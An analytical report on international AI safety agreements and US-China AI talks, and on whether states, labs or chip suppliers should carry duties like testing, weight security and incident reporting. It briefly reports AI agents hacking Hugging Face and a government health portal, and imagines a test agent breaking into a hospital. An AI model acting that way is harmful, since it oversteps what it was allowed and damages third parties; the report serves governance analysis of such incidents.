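# Compliance with international AI safety agreements and the division of duties among states and labs

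## Which agreements exist and what compliance means

International AI safety agreements are promises by states and AI companies about how they will build, test and use the most capable AI models, called frontier models. The first with wide membership was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed at a summit in England in November 2023. Since then, companies have made pledges to governments, the Council of Europe has produced a treaty, and the United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Here, a "lab" is any company or institute, private or state-owned, that trains frontier models. Most of these promises carry no penalty, so a party that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation and the other side's goodwill. Their value therefore depends on who has taken on which duty, whether that party would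 rather keep it or cheat, and whether others could detect cheating.

### Compliance, effectiveness and depth

Compliance is conduct that matches what an agreement requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or risk that the agreement caused. Depth is how far the agreement requires a party to depart from what it would otherwise have done. Compliance can be high even when depth and effectiveness are low, though people often use a high rate of compliance as a sign that an agreement works.

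Suppose two states agree that every frontier model must pass an outside safety test before release, and each state releases ten models a year. For each state, let $b$ be the number of models it would have tested each year without the agreement, $r$ the number the agreement requires, and $a$ the number it actually tests. The state complies if $a \ge r$. The agreement's depth is $r - b$, and its effectiveness is $a - b$. State A would have tested all ten models anyway, so $a = b = r = 10$. It complies fully, but depth and effectiveness are both zero. State B would have tested none without the agreement and now tests seven. It is in breach, but seven more models are tested each year because of the agreement. Ranking the states by compliance would put A above B, even though the agreement increased testing only in B.

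An inspector can count a state's tests but has to estimate $b$, what the state would have done without the agreement, because nobody observes it. In 2024, according to the defence-policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026), the United States and China agreed on the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If neither government had meant to hand that decision to a machine, which seems likely, both can comply perfectly without changing their plans. The pledge may still be useful, since a later government that wanted to hand over the decision would have to break it, openly or secretly. But a clean record of compliance would be almost no evidence of that usefulness.

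Duties are equal, or symmetric, when they are the same for every party, and unequal, or asymmetric, when their content, timing or strictness differs by party, as when one state gets a later starting date. Equal duties may still affect the parties differently. For example, a common limit on the computing power used to train a model would bind the state ahead in AI sooner than the state behind it.

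Reciprocity means making one's own conduct depend on the conduct of others. For example, a state might report its AI accidents for as long as its rival does the same. Diplomats use the word more loosely. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has spoken of a relationship with China built on "balance and reciprocity", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman named respect, fairness and reciprocity as the basis of relations (吴 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). Both seem to mean something like equal treatment, and neither attached a condition to any promise.

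Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies. It is separate from punishment, because states can find a violation and do nothing, or punish on suspicion alone.

### The main instruments

The table sets out who promised what to whom. One entry, the White House Accord, is a domestic pledge, but any international agreement on frontier AI would also have to cover the companies that signed it. The table's description of the Accord's legal status comes from NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026), which described the Accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable and attributed the phrase "morally binding" to President Trump.

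| Instrument | Who promised | To whom | Legal force | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | One another | None: a political declaration | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at the launch, others later | The British and South Korean governments as hosts, and the public | None: voluntary | None |
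| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024) | States that ratify it | One another | A treaty, binding on those states once in force | No fixed penalty; parties report to a joint conference and negotiate over disputes |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Model providers that choose to sign | The European Commission | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the binding EU AI Act | None under the Code; under the Act, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
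| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Each other | None: separate public statements | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | President Trump, who also signed | None: voluntary | None |

Only two of the six agreements are backed by law. The Council of Europe convention binds states but gives them some choice in how they apply it to private companies. The EU Code applies directly to labs, but only for the European market, and whatever legal force it has comes from the AI Act. Neither instrument puts the United States and China under a common binding rule. The two governments have made AI safety promises to each other only in the Bletchley Declaration and their bilateral arrangement, and either government can abandon those promises without legal consequence.

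### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In July, a swarm of about 700 agents running on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, which Beijing called groundless. Still, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not say how this would work.

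China's commerce ministry later described the New York session as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries. According to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识*, a ministry spokesman said it was part of the existing trade consultations, with He and Bessent as the lead officials. The AI talks therefore share a track with the truce on tariffs and export restrictions, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It seems reasonable to worry that the AI talks would end if the truce collapsed.

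The Washington summit followed within days. Beforehand, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to an AFP report published by Khaleej Times as *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. The two versions agree on the substance, which is a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents, but they differ in three places that a drafter would want to settle.

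- **The name of the thing.** The American text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents"; the Chinese text has "AI" throughout. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the new term, which is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. In a binding text the difference could matter, since a party might argue that an accident with an ordinary model was no "super intelligence" incident at all.
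- **The date.** The next exchange was to occur "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
- **Human control.** The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting, as War on the Rocks quotes it, adds that AI must remain under human control and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. The AI outcomes that the press quoted from the American fact sheet contain no such principle.

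Neither text defines what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at once that nobody had said which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent gave a few more details on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The most useful detail for judging compliance is that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which draws on the official text. Both countries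 would have the same duty, but the one whose labs have more accidents would have more to report. Bessent also described the channel as something the governments were still setting up, six weeks after the summit. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

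Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

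The larger claims came a day later, and only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, his wording varies between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which would impose very different duties. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details on what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

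Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The article also raises the question of whether a commander's approval of a whole operation would be enough or a person must confirm each strike. Until someone answers that, there is no $r$ to compare either army's conduct with, so compliance is undefined rather than low.

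#### Did the November exchange take place?

The dated promise to meet again is the only part of the September arrangement that an outsider can easily check, and even there it is unclear whether the promise was kept. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The leaders touched on AI there on 19 November. But *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue proper and said the two teams were still working out the agenda and participants.

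No readout from either government, and no press report found so far, confirms that the session announced for 27 November took place. None reports a cancellation either.

How much this matters depends on what counts as an exchange. If a conversation between presidents is enough, both sides met the deadline in Shenzhen. If the promise requires a session of the dialogue under its lead officials, compliance depends on the events of 27 November. A strict reader could take "by November" to mean before the month began, so that the parties had already missed the deadline, though Bessent's speech shows that he did not read it that way. The difficulty would not have arisen if the text had named the officials who must meet, set a last permissible day and required both sides to publish a joint notice afterwards.

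### Why analysts call it confidence-building

Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand and communicate with each other, so that they avoid accidental conflict. Arms control restricts what the parties may build, hold or deploy, and usually includes some means of verification. War on the Rocks classifies the US-China arrangement as a confidence-building measure because it would not restrain AI development in either country or shift the balance between them, and it has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written just before the White House released its fact sheet, likewise described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

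The arrangement has no depth, in the sense used above, on building models. It has a little depth on disclosure, because a government that reports an accident with one of its own labs' models reveals something it might have preferred to hide.

War on the Rocks suggests that the two governments went no further because the great powers have had little appetite for arms control since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. AI is also hard to limit by agreement because the same models serve civilian and military ends, cheating is hard to detect, and states that are unsure how much military advantage AI will bring are reluctant to accept limits. In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may be close to the most that the relationship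 can bear, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Trump's "joint guardrails" would be evidence against McGuire's view if they turned out to impose any restrictions.

The record of such measures is mixed. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. It led to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, whose work the two countries extended to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Obama used the line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. These cases show that leaders will use a hotline, but they are much weaker evidence that using it changed what the other side did. Voluntary measures are also easy to drop. In 2023 Russia stopped supplying information about its armed forces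 under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

The precedent between the United States and China is worse. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful about the AI channel because the two sides would have to admit shared vulnerabilities but would not have to trust each other first. He would want named points of contact, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore agrees that the channel would be easy to set up but doubts whether the two governments will use it well.

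Failure to use it would also be hard to detect. A government breaches a duty to notify by staying silent, but it may also be silent because it has had no accident or hasn't heard of one in a private company's data centre. The consultant Paul Triolo told Voice of America that an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger an alert. The Hugging Face break-in was such a case, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The lab may well know about such an incident before its government does. Triolo therefore thinks both governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other.

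## Deciding whether a state, a lab or a supplier carries the duty

The United States and China have promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but private companies will usually have the information about them. Most duties in an AI safety agreement have the same problem, because a government signs the agreement, a lab carries out the activity it covers, and a cloud provider may be best able to tell whether that activity happened. Drafters therefore have to decide for each duty whether to place it on the state, the lab or a supplier.

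### A procedure for placing a duty

Who should carry a duty depends on who controls the conduct, who can observe it, and whom a court, a regulator or another government could penalise for a breach. Whoever controls the conduct should normally carry the duty, because a party without control can't prevent a breach. Whoever can observe the conduct should have a separate duty to report it, especially if the party in control has a reason not to. If nobody can yet penalise the party in control, a state with jurisdiction over it has to promise to create a penalty, because compliance would otherwise depend on goodwill.

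The table applies these questions to five duties an agreement might contain. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.

| Duty | Who controls the conduct | Who can observe it | Whom others can penalise | Where to place it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a human in control of nuclear launch | The state | Almost nobody outside its command | The state, and only through other states | State |
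| Test a frontier model before release | The lab | The lab, and any outside tester with access | The lab, under domestic law | Lab, under a law that the state promises to pass and enforce |
| Protect model weights from theft | The lab and its cloud provider | The same two companies | Both, under domestic law | Lab and cloud provider |
| Report very large training runs | The lab | The lab, and whoever runs the data centre | Both, under domestic law | Lab and supplier, in separate reports |
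| Notify a foreign government of an incident | The state | The lab first, then the victims | The state through other states, the lab under domestic law | State, with a domestic reporting duty on the lab |

A duty often needs more than one carrier, as with reporting training runs. The lab knows what a run is for, while the cloud provider that supplies the computing knows how many chips ran and for how long. If both report, a government can compare their reports, and a lab that wanted to hide a run would need the cloud provider's help. This check is lost when a lab owns its data centres, because the lab and the supplier are then the same company.

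### The three routes

A treaty can place the duty on states, which then pass it to companies through domestic law. Only states can fine a company or imprison its managers, and governments have established ways of holding each other to a treaty. This approach is slow, though, and the duty can weaken if the domestic law is narrower than the treaty or nobody enforces it.

A lab can also make the promise itself. This needs no parliamentary approval, and the lab knows its own models better than any regulator does, but it can usually take the promise back. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before its models crossed a capability threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments made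 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic lowered what its own policy required rather than breaching it, so it could change its conduct and still comply. A drafter who relies on lab promises should at least ask for a notice period before a lab can withdraw one, and for a government or another outsider to be a party to the promise.

The supplier route puts the duty on the companies that sell or rent out computing power. There are few of them, and chips are physical goods that customs officers can count. The United States already uses its chip suppliers this way, though by its own decision rather than under an agreement. A rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies with American headquarters, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.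 The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures, which suggests that a control aimed at one side would be hard to turn into a duty that both accept.

Suppliers can see how much computing a customer uses and where, but not much about what the resulting model does. They are therefore suited to duties about the amount of computing, such as reporting large runs, but poorly suited to duties about testing or how a model behaves.

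### When a state answers in law for a private lab

A state isn't automatically responsible for everything that companies on its territory do. The usual reference is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under them, a company's conduct counts as the state's own if the company exercises governmental authority given to it by law, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct. An ordinary commercial lab that skips a safety test meets none of these conditions.

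The state may still be in breach of a duty of its own, and the agreement's wording determines which kind. Under a duty of result, the state guarantees an outcome, for instance that no lab on its territory will release an untested frontier model. Under a duty of due diligence, it promises to take reasonable steps towards that outcome. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence requires suitable rules and some vigilance in enforcing them against both public and private operators. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves.

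Suppose one of a state's labs secretly releases an untested model. If the state must guarantee that its labs release no untested models, it is in breach from the day of the release, however good its inspectors are. If it owes only due diligence, a breach depends on whether it had a testing law and a staffed inspectorate, and on what it did once it learned of the release.

A duty of result is much easier to judge than a duty of due diligence, since an accuser only has to show that the model went untested. But governments are reluctant to guarantee conduct they don't control. A duty of result also discourages them from inspecting labs, because catching a lab proves that the state itself is in breach. Under due diligence, catching and punishing the lab is evidence that the state complied. However, "reasonable steps" can mean very little, and a state with a weak inspectorate may honestly report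 that it found nothing.

The best compromise is probably to split the duty. The state would owe due diligence over what its labs do, but would have to achieve specific results in its own work, such as passing a testing law by a certain date, giving a named agency the power to enter a lab, and forwarding an incident report within a day. An outsider can check whether the state has done these things without deciding what was reasonable.

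### State-owned labs and labs that train abroad

A lab's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the state owns the lab. In its commentary on the 2001 articles on state responsibility, the International Law Commission treated state-owned companies as separate from the state unless they exercise governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about the particular conduct. A government could therefore own a lab outright, let it run its own training, and deny that a breach by the lab was a breach by the state. To prove otherwise, foreign governments would need evidence that the state had instructed the lab, which they seldom have.

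Penalties are weak against state-owned labs, because a fine only moves money between public accounts, and a regulator may hesitate to discipline a lab that senior officials favour. A treaty can avoid disputes over which labs a state must answer for by listing the labs for which each state accepts a duty of result, or by setting a test that outsiders can apply, such as majority ownership or the power to appoint the lab's head. States would resist such a list less if it applied to only a few duties.

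When a lab trains models in several countries, several states could act but none has to. A company might have its headquarters in one state, rent chips in a second, employ its safety staff in a third and sell everywhere. The headquarters state can penalise the company but can't inspect the data centre, while the state hosting the data centre can inspect it but may know nothing about the model, so each can plausibly say that the other was responsible.

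The treaty could make the state where a lab has its headquarters the lead state, responsible for the lab's testing and incident reports wherever the training takes place. The state where the data centre is located would have to give access to the site and require records from the operator. Both states should have to report incidents, because a duplicate report does less harm than no report. A lab might still move its headquarters to a lenient state, so the states where it sells its models need the power to refuse them.

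### What happened when treaties had to reach private firms

Oil tankers, chemical plants and foam factories have all put the state route to the test, and they gave quite different results.

Ronald Mitchell (1994), in *Regime Design Matters*, compared two ways of stopping tankers from releasing oil when emptying ballast water and washing their tanks. One was to limit how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. The other, which governments agreed in the 1970s, was to require equipment, either separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing cargo tanks with crude oil, or both. Mitchell reported that in the 1970s the oil companies' own tankers discharged about three times the limit that governments had agreed in 1969, and independent operators' tankers about thirty times. Compliance with the equipment rules was far higher. By 1991, 94% of tankers built in 1979 or earlier had one of the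 two systems, and 98% of those built after 1982 had both, as the rules required.

Both rules had states as parties and applied to largely the same ships, so the difference lay in who could see and stop a violation. A captain could discharge oil unseen at night, and even if an aircraft spotted the slick, prosecution usually fell to the state where the ship was registered. An owner could not sail without the equipment unless a shipyard, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) and an insurer cooperated. Inspectors could also check for the equipment in port and detain a ship that lacked it, which costs the owner money every day.

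Some of that compliance would have happened anyway, because washing with crude oil recovers cargo that the owner can sell, so it may have paid for itself when oil was expensive. Separate ballast tanks take up space and earn nothing, so their spread is better evidence that the rules changed conduct. For AI, Mitchell's result favours duties to install things an inspector can find, such as secure logs of training runs, over promises not to train or release a dangerous model. The comparison is weaker when the safeguard is software, because a lab could switch it off after the inspector leaves, whereas a ballast tank stays in place between ports.

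The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places its duties on states, which must then regulate individual firms. Each party must forbid banned activities by anyone on its territory and by its nationals abroad, back the ban with criminal penalties and set up a national authority. Firms must declare their work with listed chemicals to that authority if they exceed one tonne a year for most of the chemicals in the middle category of risk, or thirty tonnes for those in the lowest. The authority sends the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors then visit some of the plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes challenge inspections, which any of the 193 members can request if it suspects another. These inspections may begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused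 state cannot refuse them.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, so an average plant could expect a visit about once in twenty years, though inspectors went to the riskiest plants more often. States were uneven in passing their duties down to firms, and some two decades after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, only about three-fifths of its parties had laws covering all the main measures. The United States passed its implementing law in 1998, but American firms did not start filing their industrial declarations until 2000, and the law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century.

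The chemical convention shows that a treaty can put inspectors inside private factories worldwide, provided that each state passes the law and sets up the office needed to let them in. These inspections reach only firms whose activities the convention covers. As Sofi points out, the OPCW has the expertise to judge an AI company's tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon, but it cannot make the company hand them over.

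In the CFC-11 case, the state had accepted the duty and firms broke it anyway. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out such gases, required developing countries to end production by 2010, and China had reported doing so earlier. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, an increase of roughly a quarter. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that this was 40 to 60% of the global increase or more, which leaves part of it without a known source.

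The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers that admitted to using CFC-11, a banned gas that was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China inspected foam companies, closed illegal production sites and brought prosecutions. Global emissions of the gas fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to around their average for 2008 to 2012. The other parties to the Montreal Protocol relied on scientific reports and diplomatic pressure, and made no formal finding that China had breached the treaty.

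If China owed a result, it was in breach as soon as the production resumed. If it owed due diligence, the outcome depends on whether its inspectors should have noticed sooner, and its later crackdown counts in its favour. Either way, foreign scientists, not China, gave the warning, about five years after emissions rose. They could detect the rise because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Five years is a very long time in AI, and a violation of an AI agreement that relied on the state alone might go unnoticed for much longer, because an illegal training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

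### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty devoted to AI largely lets each state decide who carries the duty. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce its text, which obliges parties to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe (2024) accepts in its explanatory report that these measures need not include new laws and may be voluntary. A state might therefore try to meet the duty by pointing to company pledges.

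Before the text was final, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally. It wanted states to apply the full obligations to companies when they ratified. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the declarations so far differ in that Norway will apply the main obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The EU's declaration covers companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. A lab that trained a model in the Union but kept it for use elsewhere might fall outside the declaration.

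The exemptions matter more for frontier labs than the choice does.

- **National defence** is outside the convention altogether.
- **National security:** a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, whatever kind of body carries them out, though international law still governs them. A state-owned lab doing intelligence work would probably qualify.
- **Research and development** on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Training and internal testing, where some of the worst accidents may happen, would often fall here. The parties should still exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

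A state-owned lab might count as a public authority, which the Council's explanatory report defines as any entity of public law, or a private person exercising official authority. A state-owned company set up under ordinary company law is less clearly covered. Federal states can also limit their duties by reserving the right to take them on only as far as their internal division of powers allows. Where constituent states control a matter and have no constitutional duty to legislate, the federal government then need only inform them and encourage them to act. That could matter in the United States, where individual states have passed some of the AI safety laws.

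The convention is not yet in force, so none of this binds anyone as a treaty. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from states that are. If the fifth ratification came in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

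Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives reasons for the delay. Ratifying may take a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties will start to interpret it and monitor how states carry it out. The article draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning a text in binding form that so far works mainly as a signal. Signing does oblige a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. But a government gets much of the reputational benefit from signing alone, so it has little reason to ratify quickly.

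### Certifying jurisdictions instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes placing the duty on states and using trade restrictions to press them to meet it. An international AI organisation would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions whose laws and regulators meet them, leaving each state to supervise its own labs. Certified states would refuse imports of products that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and would deny those states inputs such as specialised chips. The proposal draws on civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering, where international bodies review how well states regulate and a country can lose business after a bad review.

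The proposal gives a government a reason to legislate, because its country's whole AI industry would otherwise lose markets. It would also discourage labs from moving abroad in search of weak rules, since an uncertified country could not offer them chips or customers. The international body would not need to see a lab's code or model weights, and governments might not accept the plan if it did.

Certifying states would not have caught the CFC-11 producers, at least not quickly, because a review of laws and agencies can find a sound system on paper while a few firms break the rules in a distant province. The penalty for failing a review also works best against small and medium-sized host states. The United States and China have most of the leading labs, and other countries seem unlikely to stop buying from either over a failed review. There are so few frontier labs that certifying states saves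 little inspection work compared with examining each lab directly. The case for certification rests on states' preference for keeping their secrets and legal authority at home.

### An incident report from lab to foreign government

Suppose that an agent under test at an American lab breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Under the incident channel, the US government should tell the Chinese government. *Incident reporting*, a proposal for such a system, would have each side report within 48 hours through existing secure contact points. Each report would describe the model, the failure and its effects, whether the lab has contained the failure, and the follow-up measures. The schedule below divides the 48 hours among the links in the reporting chain, starting when anyone at the lab discovers the break-in.

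| Link | Duty | Deadline after discovery | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the lab | Staff tell a named incident officer | 6 hours | They take the break-in for an ordinary bug |
| Lab to US government | Send a short report to one named agency | 24 hours | No federal law requires it |
| US government to Chinese government | Send an alert to a named contact point | 48 hours | Officials disagree on whether it is an "incident" |
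| Chinese government to the hospital, with a reply to Washington | Warn the hospital and acknowledge the alert | 54 hours | The alert gets stuck between agencies, or officials suspect a deliberate attack |

A deadline that runs from discovery is generous to the lab, but one that ran from the break-in would often expire before anyone knew of it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Under the discovery rule, however, a lab can postpone its duty by not looking, so it also needs a duty to monitor its agents and keep the logs.

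The United States has a legal gap at the second link. Lee and Hedlin found in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord requires no reports to regulators and sets no deadlines. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting arrangements, but it isn't a regulator, and somebody else would have to make its recommendations binding. Some states have reporting laws. California's generally gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A lab that took the full 15 days could comply with California law and still leave Washington unable to keep a promise to report to Beijing within 48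 hours.

Even a prompt report needs someone who can assess it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal testing centre at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in a year and British developers released only one.

If the accident happened at a Chinese lab, the gaps would be different. Beijing has broad power over its technology companies and has recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But several bodies share supervision, including the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries for industry and for science. Lee and Hedlin found no specialised central agency for AI safety. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes that can't demand a company's internal logs. A Chinese lab might report on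 time to an agency that couldn't assess the report or tell whether another agency had already sent it on. To close this gap, Beijing would have to name one agency to receive reports and give it technical staff with a right of access.

The third link depends on the word "incident", which the two governments have not yet defined. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises a worse problem: how either government would convince the other that a break-in was not a deliberate attack. An attacker would also send a message saying "our agent did this by accident". Logs from the lab would make such a message more believable, so the law at the second link should require the lab to preserve them.

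A chain of this kind fails more often than any of its links. If each of the four links works four times in five, and the failures are independent, the whole chain works in $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ of cases. If the hospital can also report to the Chinese government directly, and this works half the time, at least one warning gets through in $1 - (0.59 \times 0.5) \approx 0.70$ of cases. The numbers are invented, and in a real emergency failures would tend to happen together. Still, a second observer costs little and makes a warning much more likely to get through, and the hospital, unlike the lab, has no reason to protect the lab's reputation.

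*Incident reporting* argues that, because the two countries mistrust each other, reports should be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. That makes sense between the governments, since neither could fine the other. It makes less sense between a lab and its own government, where a purely voluntary duty would leave reporting as weak as it is now. Domestic law could protect a lab from punishment based on its own report, while penalizing it for failing to report.

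Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some use in them. The two governments could also use regular meetings to send test alerts down the whole chain, starting at a lab, and compare arrival times. A late alert would show them which link is slow before a real accident happens.

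## Choosing between equal and unequal duties for states

Two rules that both treat states equally can leave them in very different positions. Suppose the leader, the state ahead in AI, holds 10 units of computing power, and the follower, the next state behind it, holds 4. The table applies seven possible rules to these invented holdings.

| Option | Example | Leader ends with | Follower ends with | Leader's cut | Follower's cut |
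|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Neither may add computing power | 10 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Same ceiling | At most 4 units each | 4 | 4 | 60% | 0% |
| Same percentage cut | Each gives up half | 5 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Fixed ratio | 5 to 3, within a total of 8 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| Two classes of party | The leader gives up half; the follower only has to stop growing | 5 | 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Later deadline with payment | Each gives up half, but the follower has five more years and the leader pays its costs | 5 | 4 for five years, then 2 | 50% | 0%, then 50% |
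| Self-set targets | Each state names its own limit, here 9 and 6 | 9 | Up to 6 | 10% | None, with room to grow by half |

The freeze, the common ceiling and the percentage cut all apply the same rule to both states. But the ceiling ends the leader's advantage, while the freeze and the percentage cut preserve its ratio of 2.5 to 1. The 5 to 3 ratio is openly unequal, yet the follower would probably prefer it to both states cutting by half, because the follower would keep 3 units instead of 2 and the leader would keep 5 either way.

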